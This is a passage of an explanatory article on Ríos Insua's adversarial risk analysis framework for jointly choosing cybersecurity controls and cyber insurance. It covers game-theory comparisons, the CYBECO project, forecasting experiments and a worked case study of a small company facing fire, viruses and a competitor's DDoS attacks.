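# David Ríos Insua's adversarial risk analysis for cybersecurity and cyber insurance

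## Why model the attacker in cybersecurity risk management?

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) is a method for deciding how to defend against an intelligent opponent whose aims and beliefs are uncertain. The decision maker models the opponent's decision, uses that model to forecast what the opponent will do, and then picks the best response. David Ríos Insua (often printed as Rios Insua), a mathematician at the Institute of Mathematical Sciences (ICMAT) in Madrid, is one of the founders of the method and has led its use in computer security. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira et al., Risk Analysis, online 2019, print 2021), the central work in this area, sets out a way for an organisation to choose security controls and cyber insurance together. CYBECO, a European Union research project on cyber insurance, supported the work.

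The organisation has a limited budget to divide between security controls and insurance. Controls such as firewalls, staff training and backups lower the chance of an incident or the damage it does, while insurance moves part of the loss to the insurer. Insurers usually charge less to companies with better controls, so a company that settles one before considering the other may overpay for both.

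Some threats are accidents, such as fires. A smoke detector limits the damage from a fire but doesn't change the chance of one starting. A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website with traffic from many computers until nobody can reach it. Someone has to decide to launch it, and that person can look at the site's defences first. If the site can absorb the flood, the attack may no longer be worth launching. The probability of an attack therefore depends on which defences the organisation buys, and a count of last year's attacks is a poor guide to next year's. In ARA, the organisation receiving the advice is called the Defender and its opponent is called the Attacker.

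### Risk matrices and their faults

Many organisations rank their risks with a risk matrix, a table with likelihood categories along one side and severity categories along the other. Each cell has a rating, often a colour, and the organisation deals with the highest-rated risks first.

Suppose a company rates both a yearly likelihood between 10% and 50% and a loss between €10,000 and €1 million as medium. Risk A has a 12% chance of costing €15,000, an average loss of €1,800 a year. Risk B has a 45% chance of costing €900,000, an average of €405,000. Both fall in the risk matrix's medium-medium cell, though B's average loss is 225 times as large. A control that removes the risk for €5,000 a year would be well worth buying for B but not for A, and the matrix doesn't show this difference.

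It can also get the order wrong. Risk C has a 9% chance of costing €950,000. Its likelihood is rated low, so it ranks below A, even though its average loss is €85,500, more than 47 times A's.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that such cases do not arise only from badly drawn categories. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. Where frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, decisions based on the matrix can be worse than random ones. The categories do not contain enough information to allocate a budget well, and two users may give the same risk opposite ratings because rating severity requires judgement when the consequences are uncertain. Cox did not recommend abandoning matrices, but advised using them with caution and explaining the judgements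 behind them.

Rios Insua and colleagues rely on this critique. They found risk matrices in most of the established frameworks for managing cyber risk, and they also object that few of these frameworks explicitly account for the fact that some threats are intentional. They do not propose discarding the frameworks. ISO 27005, the international guidance on information security risk, and MAGERIT, the Spanish government's method, offer long catalogues of assets, threats and controls, with detailed advice on implementing countermeasures. An analyst who starts from such a list is less likely to forget something, and the article's case study takes fire and computer viruses from MAGERIT's catalogue.

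The complaint about intention is slightly dated, since it refers to the 2011 edition of ISO 27005. The fourth edition, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), notes that a human source of risk can be intentional or unintentional. It also introduces risk scenarios, which are sequences of events that lead from a first cause to an unwanted consequence. This describes the threat better, but an analyst who has labelled a threat intentional still needs a probability for it. Risk matrices are also still in use. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that the UK's 2025 National Risk Register plots dangers from pandemics to cyber attacks on one.

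### Expected utility, influence diagrams and common knowledge

The framework uses expected utility instead of coloured cells. Expected utility is the average value of a choice's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities and adjusted for attitude to risk. This adjustment can change whether a company should buy insurance. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of losing €100,000 and is offered full cover for €1,200. Its average loss without insurance is €1,000, so it would decline if it considered only averages. But suppose it assigns a utility of 1 to losing nothing, 0 to losing €100,000, and 0.995 to losing €1,200, because it has little aversion to a small certain loss. Going without insurance then has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99, while buying the policy gives 0.995, so the company should buy.

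Rios Insua and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to whole packages. For a security portfolio *e* (the set of controls) and an insurance product *i*, in simplified form:

expected utility of (*e*, *i*) = sum over all outcomes of [probability of the outcome given *e* and *i*] × [utility of the total cost]

The total cost includes normal operation, the controls, the premium and any damage the organisation still has to bear. The best combination of controls and insurance is the one with the highest expected utility among those that the budget and the law allow. Before looking at any controls, the analyst can also compare the expected utility of a year without incidents with that of a year exposed to all the threats. A large gap means the risks deserve attention.

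An influence diagram shows the complicated ways in which the probabilities in this sum depend on one another. It is a graph with rectangles for decisions, ovals for uncertain events and, in CYBECO's version, hexagons for the values someone places on the results. An arrow into an event or a value marks an influence on it, while an arrow into a decision means that the decision maker knows the earlier result when choosing. In a bi-agent influence diagram, the Defender's and the Attacker's nodes have different shades, and events that matter to both have stripes. The DDoS attack appears there as a rectangle because it is the Attacker's decision, while the fire remains an oval.

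Game theory, the standard mathematics of conflict between reasoning opponents, already treats an attack as a decision. Its solution is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The classical theory assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, knows that the other knows this, and so on. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) find this assumption hard to believe even for an auction. With three bidders, A and B may hold different views of what the item is worth to C, and each has reason to hide them. In cybersecurity, opponents deliberately conceal information, and a company may not know who its opponents are.

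Game theorists can model secrets using John Harsanyi's approach, in which each player has a private "type" that fixes the player's aims and beliefs. The usual solution assumes that everyone starts from the same probabilities over types, so it still requires common knowledge, but of the probabilities instead of the types themselves. Banks and colleagues consider this also unrealistic for security. They object too that equilibrium solutions tend to be expensive, because they are designed for the most damaging thing an opponent could do, and that a game may have several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them. They concede that none of these objections is decisive.

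### Where adversarial risk analysis came from

The alternative goes back to 1982, when Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued that a player should treat the opponent's move like any other unknown, assign it a subjective probability and maximise expected utility. This is the Bayesian view, in which a probability expresses someone's degree of belief. Howard Raiffa's book on negotiation, published the same year, likewise advised one party based on a realistic description of how the others would behave, without requiring everyone to be perfectly rational.

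A bidder in a sealed-bid auction can use this approach without anyone agreeing with her probabilities or her rival knowing them. Banks and colleagues imagine Daphne bidding against Apollo for a rare book. Suppose the book is worth €100 to her, and she thinks a bid of €60 has a 30% chance of winning, €80 a 70% chance and €90 an 85% chance. Her expected profits are €12, €14 and €8.50, so of the three she should bid €80.

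Harsanyi objected to Kadane and Larkey that the opponent is reasoning too, and that a sensible forecast of the opponent's actions should use that fact. Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) is in effect a reply. The Defender works through the Attacker's decision, puts probability distributions on the aims and beliefs she cannot observe, and derives her forecast from the result. Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks presented the method under its present name in 2009 and published a book on it, *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, in 2015. The cybersecurity framework takes its bi-agent diagrams and its way of expressing uncertainty about the Attacker from that book. Banks and colleagues admit that the mathematics can become as complex as game theory's, and that every version of the method takes significant effort.

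Cyber applications began before the book came out. In *A Graphical Adversarial Risk Analysis Model for Oil and Gas Drilling Cybersecurity*, Couce Vieira, Houmb and Rios Insua (2014) modelled an attack on the control systems of an offshore rig. The driller first decides whether to pay for more protection and whether to install a forensic system that could identify an intruder. For the remaining risk, it can abandon the operation, buy insurance or accept the loss. A criminal group then decides whether to attack. If it does, the driller must choose between stopping work, which is costly because operations typically run to about $300,000 a day, and drilling on at the risk of worse damage. The example used figures that were only plausible, so it shows how to set up the problem but gives no evidence about real rigs. Its treatment of insurance was also much cruder than in the later framework, where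 several products compete and their prices vary with the security controls.

### The cyber insurance market, then and now

Cyber insurance appeared in the mid-to-late 1990s to cover claims from customers and business partners over online content or data breaches. Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, describe a broader product today. A typical policy covers the company's own losses, such as business interruption and data recovery, and its liabilities to others, including the cost of lawsuits and regulatory investigations. Companies can buy a separate policy or add cyber cover to an existing one.

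Ríos Insua and colleagues wrote that the cyber insurance market had "yet to take off". Insurers could not form an overall picture of the risk, partly because they lacked a large enough statistical sample, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. Couce Vieira and colleagues had already noted that organisations are reluctant to disclose intrusions, which contributes to the shortage. Past losses are also somewhat less useful as evidence where attackers change their methods. Buyers, meanwhile, found it difficult to decide whether a policy was worth having.

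Pain and Romanosky estimate that worldwide cyber insurance premiums grew from less than $1.5 billion in 2013 to about $16 billion in 2025. The reinsurer Munich Re reports a slightly lower figure for 2025, nearly $15 billion, in its *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026* (2026). Part of the growth came from higher prices in 2021 and 2022, and cyber cover still brings in only about 1% of property and casualty insurance revenue.

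Growth has also slowed. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* projects premiums of $16.4 billion for 2026 and reports growth of 5% a year since 2022, with prices falling for a fourth year running. Munich Re expects around $28 billion by 2030. Premiums would have to grow by about 13% a year to reach that from $15 billion in five years, well above the recent rate.

Uptake depends heavily on size. These are Swiss Re's estimates, with the revenue bands that Pain and Romanosky print for North America and Europe:

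| Annual revenue | Share of companies with cyber insurance |
|---|---|
| Below $10 million | 5–10% |
| $10 million to $100 million | 10–20% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 40–50% |
| Above $1 billion | 60–70% |

The 2019 conclusion is therefore out of date for large companies, but it still holds for small ones like the company in the framework's case study.

In late 2025, 47% of British businesses surveyed by the UK's science and technology ministry (DSIT) reported some insurance against cyber risks (*Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 2026). Most of them had it as part of a wider policy, and only 10% held a specific cyber policy. Another 22% did not know whether they had any, although the interviewers had asked for the person most responsible for cybersecurity. Among businesses without cover, 19% said it cost too much, 34% said it was not a budget priority, and 39% said they were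 unaware that such insurance existed. A better method for choosing a policy would not help this last group.

The insurers' shortage of data has eased but not disappeared. Swiss Re now runs an in-house database that represents roughly 70% of the global cyber insurance market. Yet Pain and Romanosky, writing for an association of insurance companies, report that most insurers still struggle to assess cyber risks accurately, because they see little of their clients' internal security and because the threats change fast. They also cite a survey of security leaders in the US, the UK and Ireland in which 71% said they might not report a data breach. A model of the attacker's decision is most useful, but also hardest to check, when records are thin and past attacks may not predict future ones.

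### CYBECO

CYBECO, short for "Supporting Cyberinsurance from a Behavioural Choice Perspective", ran from 1 May 2017 to 30 April 2019, with Ríos Insua as its scientific director. The EU's Horizon 2020 research programme paid about €2 million, according to the business-technology fair DES, which also described how the seven partners divided the work. Trek Consulting in Greece coordinated the project and ICMAT built the risk models. Delft University of Technology connected the models to the technical side of cybersecurity, and Intrasoft International in Luxembourg wrote the software. Devstat, a statistics consultancy in Valencia, ran the experiments with Northumbria University. AXA Technology Services in France provided insurance expertise.

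According to ICMAT's *Supporting Cyberinsurance from a Behavioural Choice Perspective*, the project aimed to use ARA to help insurers account for attackers' behaviour when they estimate risks and set premiums. It also aimed to use behavioural experiments to study how people who run computer systems decide about insurance, and then help them decide better. In *CYBECO*, Vassileiadis, Couce Vieira and colleagues (2019) mapped what insurers, brokers, companies and regulators each want from the cyber insurance market. They matched those goals to possible government measures, such as a shared European record of cyber incidents, which would give insurers some of the data they lack.

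According to its closing report, CORDIS's *Supporting Cyberinsurance from a Behavioural Choice Perspective*, the project delivered most of what it had promised. The report lists the modelling framework, implemented in the programming language R; further models for reinsurance and for an insurer deciding whether to grant a policy; three experiments; a set of policy proposals; and an online Toolbox with versions for experts and non-experts. It also lists 24 publications, of which nine had been published, seven were under submission and eight had not yet been submitted. AXA, a consortium member, validated the Toolbox, but this was not an independent test, because AXA sells cyber insurance and the AXA-ICMAT Chair on Adversarial Risk Analysis, which Ríos Insua held, helped fund the framework article.

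## How does the framework forecast what an attacker will do?

Ríos Insua and colleagues build their model in stages and add the Attacker last. The earlier stages set out the Defender's problem, which can't be solved without a probability for the attack.

### The Defender's problem

The first stage covers a normal year. The organisation doesn't know exactly what its systems will cost to run, so the analyst puts a probability distribution on that cost (cₙ). The second stage adds threats (t₁, t₂, …) and the losses they cause (x₁, x₂, …). One threat can damage several assets, as when a fire destroys both offices and computers, so each loss depends on all the threats that occur. The analyst then adds the controls (e) and their cost (cₑ). Insurance (i) is a separate decision because its premium (cᵢ) depends on the controls.

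Written out in full, the expected utility of a package is then

ψ(e, i) = ∫ u(cₙ + cₑ + cᵢ + x₁ + x₂ + …) × p(cₙ) × p(cₑ | e) × p(cᵢ | i, e) × p(x₁ | t, e, i) × p(x₂ | t, e, i) × … × p(t | e)

Here u is the Defender's utility for a total cost, p is a probability, the vertical bar means "given", and t stands for all the threats together. The integral replaces the simplified sum in the previous section, and the Defender again looks for the package with the highest ψ(e, i).

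Ordinary risk analysis is enough to estimate most of these terms. For instance, fire-service records can supply the chance of a fire. But for a deliberate attack a, the Defender needs p(a | e), the probability that someone launches it after seeing controls e. She has no records of this for controls she has never used.

### Simulating the Attacker

In the defence-attack model, the Defender installs her controls, and the Attacker observes them and decides what to do. The model assumes that he also maximises expected utility. If the Defender knew his utility function and his probabilities, she could work out the value of each attack to him and predict the best one with certainty. She doesn't know them, so she uses a random utility Uₐ and random probabilities Pₐ, which are distributions over what his preferences and beliefs might be. His best attack, A*(e), then becomes random too:

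A*(e) = the attack a that maximises ∫ Uₐ(a, x) × Pₐ(x | t, a, e) × Pₐ(t | e)

p(a | e) = P(A*(e) = a)

In other words, the forecast for an attack is the share of plausible Attackers for whom it would be the best choice. Algorithm 1 in the article estimates this share by Monte Carlo simulation. For each set of controls, the computer does the following:

1. It draws one utility function and one set of beliefs for the Attacker.
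2. It calculates the expected utility of every option for that Attacker, including doing nothing, and records the best.
3. It repeats this many times and counts how often each option came out best.

*Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, by Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues, gives a small example. The Attacker values a successful attack at 1, a failed attack at 0 and staying away at some number in between. He attacks if he thinks his chance of success is higher than that number. The Defender thinks the number is probably low, with an average of one third. She also thinks he would estimate his chance of success at 50% to 100% against an undefended system and 10% to 40% against a defended one.

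One draw for the defended system might put a value of 0.25 on staying away and give a 35% chance of success, so that Attacker attacks. Another might give 0.5 and 20%, so that Attacker stays away. After a million draws, attacking was the better choice in 92% of cases without the defence and 43% with it.

The 43% comes from the Defender's ignorance about the Attacker, not from randomness in his choice. If she learned that he valued staying away at exactly 0.5, her forecast for the defended system would fall to zero. The forecast depends on e and not on i, so the diagram would need an extra arrow to represent an Attacker who prefers insured victims because they can afford to pay.

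### When the Defender can respond

Some defences, such as disconnecting a machine or restoring files from backups, are used only after an attack has begun. The article handles these with a defence-attack-defence model, which splits the controls into a preventive part, eₚ, and a reactive part, eᵣ. The Defender chooses eₚ, the Attacker sees it and acts, and the Defender then chooses eᵣ knowing what has happened. The 2014 model of the offshore drilling rig already had this structure.

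The analyst works backward. She first finds the best response to each attack under each set of preventive controls. She then simulates the Attacker as before to get p(a | eₚ), and finally picks the preventive controls with the highest expected utility. Prevention and recovery may share a budget, so money spent on prevention can leave less for recovery.

### A worked comparison with game theory

An appendix to the article applies ARA and standard game theory to the same problem. An organisation must link two data centres on a campus it shares with other institutions, and an insider may try to steal the data in transit. The organisation can use the campus network with encryption and other protection (d1), use it without protection (d2), or install a dedicated line (d3), which the insider cannot attack.

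Protection costs 25,000 and the dedicated line 100,000. Losing all the data would cost 300,000, and losing part of it proportionately less. If attacked, the Defender expects to lose 30% of the data on average with protection and 60% without (the printed figure is 70%, but the article's distribution averages 60%). Her utility for a total cost c is 1 − e^(0.00003c), which makes large losses disproportionately worse than small ones. A cost of 100,000 has a utility of about −19, and a cost of 325,000 about −17,000.

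In the game-theory version, the Defender knows the Attacker's figures. An attack costs the Attacker 12,000, and stealing all the data would bring him 33,000. He expects to get 26% of it from the protected network, worth about 8,700, and 62% from the unprotected one, worth about 20,400. He would therefore attack only the unprotected network, even though he is somewhat fond of risk, so the Defender chooses the protected campus network. The article's table adds the cost of the attack to the Attacker's gain, but its results make sense only if the cost is subtracted.

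In the ARA version she has only ranges. The attack costs him between 10,000 and 20,000, the full data are worth between 10,000 and 50,000 to him, and his fondness for risk and his expected haul vary as well. Now some of the simulated Attackers do attack the protected network, and the best choice changes:

| Option | Attack probability, game theory | Defender's expected utility | Attack probability, ARA | Defender's expected utility |
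|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected campus network (d1) | 0 | −1.117 | 0.180 | −110.99 |
| Unprotected campus network (d2) | 1 | −2,960.141 | 0.567 | −1,753.933 |
| Dedicated line (d3) | 0 | −19.086 | 0 | −19.086 |

The article swaps the game-theory utilities of d2 and d3, and the table above corrects this. The dedicated line is certain to cost 100,000, so its utility must be 1 − e³ = −19.086. The error doesn't affect the choice of d1.

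How likely must an attack be before the dedicated line wins? The ARA figure for the protected network is an average of two cases, 0.82 × (−1.117) + 0.18 × (utility if attacked), so the utility if attacked is about −611. The two options are equally good when the attack probability p satisfies

−1.117 × (1 − p) − 611 × p = −19.086

which gives p ≈ 0.029. Working directly from the distribution of losses, without the article's simulation noise, gives 0.031. So the dedicated line wins once the attack probability exceeds about 3%. The 18% itself looks too high. Averaging over the Attacker's possible hauls, as the formula for A*(e) requires, gives roughly 12% for the same ranges, but that is still about four times the threshold.

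The threshold is this low because the Defender is very averse to large losses. With an 18% chance of attack, the protected network costs 25,000 + 0.18 × 0.30 × 300,000 = 41,200 on average, much less than the dedicated line. A Defender who cared only about average cost would keep the protected network unless the attack probability exceeded 83%, so ARA and game theory would lead her to the same choice. The example shows that a forecast of "no attack" can be dangerously overconfident, but how much this matters depends on the Defender's utility function.

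### Who supplies the distributions?

The Defender, with help from experts, assigns subjective probabilities to the attacker's aims, beliefs and resources. Banks and colleagues argue that a Bayesian should be comfortable doing this, but that principle doesn't make the probabilities accurate.

The chapter by Ríos Insua and colleagues on expert judgement suggests that if the Defender thinks the Attacker knows roughly what she knows, she can start from her own estimate of his chance of success and allow for uncertainty around it. She can build his utility from the costs and benefits of an attack, treating his attitude to risk as uncertain. She can then revise these beliefs using data. For example, she might model his belief about his chance of success as a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 8, which has an average of 20%. If four of five attempts succeed, the parameters become 6 and 9 and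 the average rises to 40%.

The chapter also argues that this breakdown into simpler questions gives more precise forecasts than asking experts directly how likely an attack is. Its simulation found a variance of about 0.056 for direct guesses and 0.000022 for ARA, about 2,500 times smaller. This comparison is close to meaningless because the two variances measure different things. The direct guesses were spread evenly over every pair of probabilities in which defending makes an attack less likely, while the ARA forecasts all used the same input distributions and differed only through simulation noise. The exact ARA forecast for an undefended system is two thirds, so the sampling variance with 10,000 draws is (2/3 × 1/3) / 10,000 = 0.000022, the reported figure. More draws would shrink it further, but two experts who entered different distributions could still get very different forecasts.

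### Must the Attacker maximise expected utility?

Banks and colleagues let the analyst replace expected utility with another rule, such as prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains. She can also mix rules. For example, she might give a one-third chance each to an opponent who seeks an equilibrium, one who doesn't think strategically, and one who responds to a non-strategic Defender. Her forecast is the weighted average of the forecasts for these three types. This makes the method more flexible, but she also has to choose the weights and build a model for each type of opponent.

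Mutual second-guessing ("I think that he thinks that I think…") could in principle go on forever. The defence-attack model involves little of it, because the Attacker sees the Defender's controls and doesn't have to guess them. If both sides move at the same time, or if the Defender can hide a control, the Attacker has to guess and the Defender has to model his guess. Banks and colleagues advise her to stop at the level where she has no more useful information and to use a deliberately vague probability distribution there. They cite studies in which people rarely reason more than two levels deep, except in highly structured games such as chess. This stopping rule is sensible for the analyst, but a third level of reasoning could still change the answer.

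### Games with private information

The comparison in the appendix is a little unfair to game theory because it assumes the game theorist knows the Attacker's utilities and beliefs exactly. Harsanyi's games with private types, introduced in the previous section, do not require this assumption. Banks and colleagues prove that ARA and Harsanyi's approach give the same solution in the sequential defence-attack game. Each random draw of the Attacker's utilities and beliefs in ARA corresponds to a "type" of Attacker in Harsanyi's game, and the distribution of the draws corresponds to the prior over types. A game theorist who shared the Defender's doubts about the insider would therefore also have installed the dedicated line.

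The objection that both players must share the prior matters little in practice in this game, because the Attacker responds to controls he can see and only the Defender needs a prior. Banks and colleagues describe ARA's contribution here as a formal way to specify the types and their probabilities, which game theory otherwise takes as given. This claim is more modest and more convincing than the claim that ARA gives better answers. When the players move simultaneously, the ARA and game-theoretic solutions can differ, and the common prior matters more.

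### Bayesian networks instead of simulation

Wang and Neil (2021), in *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples*, propose doing the calculation with a Bayesian network instead of Monte Carlo simulation. A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain quantities in which the probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities that point to it. Commercial software can solve such a network automatically, even when it mixes yes-or-no events with continuous quantities such as the length of an attack. They argue that Monte Carlo simulation becomes slow when the two sides take many turns, and that it cannot take in new observations as they arrive.

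In the simplest example, an attack costs the Attacker 100 and earns him 200 if it succeeds. It has an 80% chance of success against an undefended asset and a 20% chance against a defended one. His expected profit is therefore 0.8 × 200 − 100 = 60 without the defence and 0.2 × 200 − 100 = −60 with it, so he attacks only if the asset is undefended. Defending costs the Defender 100 and deters the attack, while not defending would cost her 0.8 × 200 = 160 on average, so she defends.

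This approach is fast and clear, but it leaves out the central idea of ARA. The example assumes one set of utilities for the Attacker and predicts one best response with certainty. If success were worth more than 500 to him, he would attack the defended asset too, and the Defender has assigned no probability to that case. The larger examples include uncertain quantities but average over them before choosing the Attacker's best move.

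The same limitation appears when the model is updated with new evidence. In an example that runs over a working week, the Defender buys 12 hours of protection on Monday and predicts no attack on Tuesday, but a 24-hour attack arrives. On Wednesday the updated model reasonably recommends 24 hours of protection, but it again predicts no attack for Thursday, when a 12-hour attack occurs. The network has recorded the first attack without updating the Attacker's assumed preferences. It could update them if its builder treated the Attacker's utilities as uncertain and used observed attacks to revise them.

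### An experiment on forecasting

In *The human factor in cybersecurity*, Gómez González (2021) tested whether forecasts built in this way are more accurate than plain guesses. The experiment took place in a laboratory in Spain in April 2019. The thesis's introduction gives the number of participants as 100, but the chapter on the experiment reports 96. They forecast whether, in the next 30 days, Theresa May would call an election, Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a cannabis-based drink, and the tennis player Rafael Nadal would enter a hard-court tournament. Their pay depended partly on their accuracy.

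For each decision, participants first guessed directly how likely it was. They then estimated the minimum chance of success at which the person would act, and the actual chance of success. Finally, they could revise their first guess. The minimum and actual chances are the inputs to the Attacker's problem, and Gómez González combined them using several rules. Suppose someone answered that May would call an election if she had at least a 60% chance of winning, and that her actual chance was 70%. Strict expected utility then forecasts an election with certainty. Dividing the actual chance by the sum of the two numbers gives 0.7 / 1.3 = 54%, and the multinomial logit, a rule from economics, gives 52%.

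The experiment measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 or 0). Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Strict expected utility did worse than the direct guesses because its forecasts were so extreme, while the two softer rules did better. Thinking through the ingredients improved people's own guesses by an average of only 0.009.

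*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same 288 forecasts and added a proper ARA rule, which allows for uncertainty about both ingredients. This rule also beat the direct guesses but had no clear advantage over the two softer rules. Among people who changed their guess after thinking it through, the score improved by 0.05. The *International Journal of Forecasting* published the study in 2025 (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2025).

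The improvement is real, but it may have little to do with understanding the adversary. Gomez and colleagues report that around half of the combined forecasts scored worse than 0.25, whichever rule they used. This happens only when a forecast is on the wrong side of 50%, so the rules picked the right side about as often as random guessing would. The softer rules made the forecasts less confident. The multinomial logit always stays between 27% and 73%, whatever the participant answers. The ARA rule moved forecasts towards 50% for people who rated their own knowledge as low. It did so on a scale the researchers had chosen, because they never asked participants how uncertain they were about the two ingredients. A fairer test would compare these forecasts with direct guesses moved towards 50% by the same amount.

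The best score, 0.194, came from averaging the forecasts of the participants whose answers were consistent on all three questions, about 36% of the total. Averaging usually improves forecasts, so it's unclear how much selecting these participants helped.

The 288 forecasts also concern only three events, and a method could do well on so few by luck. None of the events involved computer security. ARA was designed for adversaries who respond to the forecaster's defences, and none of the three people was doing that. Gomez and colleagues call for larger experiments in specific fields such as cybersecurity, and for comparisons with other methods such as role-playing, in which people act out the adversary's part.

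## What does the framework advise a small company to buy?

Rios Insua and colleagues work through one full case, that of a Spanish company with 60 employees, 90 computers and online services that customers depend on. They simplified a real example, masked its data for confidentiality, and offer it as a template for more complex problems. The company plans one year ahead and faces three threats: fire, computer viruses and a DDoS attack by its only competitor. The model treats fires as random events, and viruses too, because most of them spread automatically. The competitor chooses how many times to attack, from zero to 30.

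The company's premises are worth €5 million and its computers €200,000. It has half the market, worth €1.5 million in expected profit next year. To protect all this it can buy:

- an anti-fire system for €1,500
- a firewall for €2,250
- risk mitigation procedures for €2,000
- a cloud service that absorbs DDoS traffic, with a capacity of 2, 5, 10 or 1,000 gigabits per second (Gbps), for €2,400, €3,600, €4,800 or €12,000.

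The first three are yes-or-no choices and the last has five options, including none, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 40 security portfolios. The company can combine each with one of four insurance options, which makes 160 packages. Premiums depend on the controls:

| Insurance | Cover | No controls | Anti-fire system | Firewall or DDoS service | Procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
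| Traditional | 80% of fire damage to buildings and contents | €500 | €300 | €500 | €500 |
| Cyber | 80% of cyber expenses, such as virus removal and legal costs | €300 | €300 | €200 | €250 |
| Comprehensive | Both | €700 | €500 | €600 | €650 |

None of the policies covers customers lost after a DDoS attack.

### Where the numbers come from

The fire risk has the best data. Between 2005 and 2009, firefighters in the Spanish city of Vitoria dealt with 147 fires among about 1,300 industrial buildings, which gives a yearly probability of roughly 2.2% per building. These fires lasted 78 minutes on average. The other estimates came from experts, who judged that a two-hour fire would destroy everything, with damage proportional to the fire's duration, and that the anti-fire system would cut a typical fire to about 10 minutes and nearly all fires to under an hour.

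The article takes a worldwide virus infection rate of 33% from the security company Panda and applies it to each computer every month, which gives about 356 infections a year. The firewall cuts the monthly rate to 0.5%, or about five infections a year, and the procedures halve the remaining rate. The article gives no source for either effect. Each infection costs €31 in repairs and, on average, €14 in lost working time.

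The DDoS figures come from industry reports of 2015 to 2017. An average attack lasted four hours, and the article assumes that the competitor rents a platform capable of about 5 Gbps. An attack succeeds if its traffic exceeds the capacity of the cloud service. The damage estimate is based on a judgement that the company would lose all its customers after five to eight days offline, so each hour costs it roughly €10,000.

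### The competitor's decision

The Attacker gains every euro of market share that the Defender loses. Each attempt costs him €792, the price of renting a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) for a day, and carries a 0.2% risk of detection. Detection would cost him about €2.43 million on average, of which €1.5 million comes from a ban on operating and most of the rest from compensation, fines and damage to his reputation.

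As in the general method, the Defender puts ranges around the Attacker's estimates and preferences. She also assumes that he likes risk. To model this, she rescales his possible results to run from 0 to 1 and raises them to a power between 8 and 10. With a power of 9, a result of 0.8 is worth 512 times as much to him as a result of 0.4, so he cares much more about large wins than about the difference between a bad result and a terrible one.

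Simulating 20,000 Attackers for each level of protection gave the forecasts below. The last column, which is not from the article, multiplies the chance that an attempt succeeds by four hours of lost market share, using the Defender's inputs.

| DDoS protection | Forecast number of attempts | Attacker's average gain per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 to 30 | €40,600 |
| 2 Gbps | 18 to 30 | €38,500 |
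| 5 Gbps | 12 to 30 | €17,900 |
| 10 Gbps | 1 to 30 | €1,200 |
| 1,000 Gbps | 0 | €0 |

An attack is certain at every level except the highest, where it never happens.

### The recommended package

The best package consists of the 1,000 Gbps service, the firewall, the anti-fire system and comprehensive insurance, with an expected utility of 0.9954. Buying nothing is the worst option, at 0.8242. On the article's utility scale, these values are equivalent to certain losses of about €20,400 and €825,000. Most of the €20,400 is the price of the package, about €16,250.

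The second-best package, at 0.9950, is the best package with traditional insurance instead of comprehensive. The third-best, at 0.9949, is the best package plus the procedures, which cost €2,000 but prevent fewer than three infections a year once there is a firewall.

With a budget of €8,000, the company can't afford the largest DDoS protection service. The best choice is then the firewall, the 10 Gbps service and comprehensive insurance, for €7,650. Adding the anti-fire system would exceed the budget.

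Rios Insua and colleagues also tested how far the advice depends on the fire rate. The full package stays best until the yearly probability of a fire falls from 2.2% to about 0.9%. Below that, the company should drop the anti-fire system and keep everything else. They report no similar test for the Attacker's inputs, which are much less certain.

### Checking the advice on insurance

The calculations from here to the end of the case are not in the article, but they use its published inputs. The first concerns fire insurance. With the anti-fire system, the average fire lasts 24.6 minutes and destroys 20.5% of the premises and computers. The insurer's expected payout is therefore

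0.022 × 0.205 × €5,200,000 × 0.8 ≈ €18,800 a year

for a premium of €300 (traditional) or €500 (comprehensive). No insurer could stay in business at those prices. The discount is also odd. The anti-fire system lowers the expected payout by about €26,000 and the premium by only €200.

The error may be in the damage estimate rather than the premiums. If damage is proportional to a fire's duration and a two-hour fire destroys the whole building, then the average fire, which lasts 78 minutes, destroys 65% of it. The Vitoria figures cover fires that the fire service attended, and many of those probably did far less damage.

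The article describes the company as risk averse, but the printed utility function makes it risk seeking. Under that function, the company would pay at most €2.66 million to avoid a coin toss between losing nothing and losing €7 million, which costs €3.5 million on average. A risk-averse company would pay more than €3.5 million. At a premium equal to the expected payout, this company would rather go uninsured. Insurance is the best choice in the model because the policies are nearly free, so the case doesn't show that a company like this should buy insurance at a realistic price.

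The second check covers the cyber part of the policy. With a firewall, the company expects 5.4 infections a year at €31 each. Comprehensive insurance would pay 80% of that, about €134, and costs €100 to €200 more than traditional insurance, so the two should be nearly tied. Yet the reported lead of comprehensive insurance, 0.0004 in utility, is worth about €1,800. Random error in the simulation would typically be only about €360 for such a comparison, so it does not explain the lead well either.

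The utility of 0.8242 for buying nothing doesn't match the inputs either. About 28 successful attacks of four hours each would cost the company roughly €1.1 million in market share, which gives a utility of about 0.75. Buying nothing would still rank last.

### Would the competitor really attack?

The most expensive item on the list is the 1,000 Gbps service, at €7,200 more than the 10 Gbps one. The reason to buy it is the forecast that the competitor would attack the smaller service anyway. But an attempt against 10 Gbps has only a 2.9% chance of success. It earns the Attacker €1,200 on average and costs him

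€792 + 0.002 × €2,430,000 ≈ €5,650.

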